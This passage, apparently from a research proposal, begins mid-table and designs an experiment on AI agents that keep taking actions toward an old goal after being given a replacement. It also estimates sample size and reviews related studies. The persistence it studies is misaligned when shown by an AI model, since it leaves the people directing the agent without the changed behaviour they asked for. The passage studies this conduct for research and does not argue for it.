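| Prompt to think that does not name the goal | Fewer old actions | Little change | Little change |
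| New goal named just before acting | Almost no old actions | Some old actions remain | Almost no old actions |

The experiment would need about 350 independent cases per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of old actions from 40% to 30%. Liu and colleagues already have 458 pairs of original and replacement tasks.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment by December 2026. Liu and colleagues trained a model and changed its task, but did not vary the stakes or the price of tokens. Fan and colleagues varied the value of questions without changing the goal. Menon and colleagues changed the goal and compared models with thinking on or off, but did not put a price on thinking. The nearest published proposal is in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, where Zhang (2026) suggests correcting an agent's evidence partway through a task and measuring how many outdated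 conclusions survive. This would change the facts the agent relies on, but not its goal.
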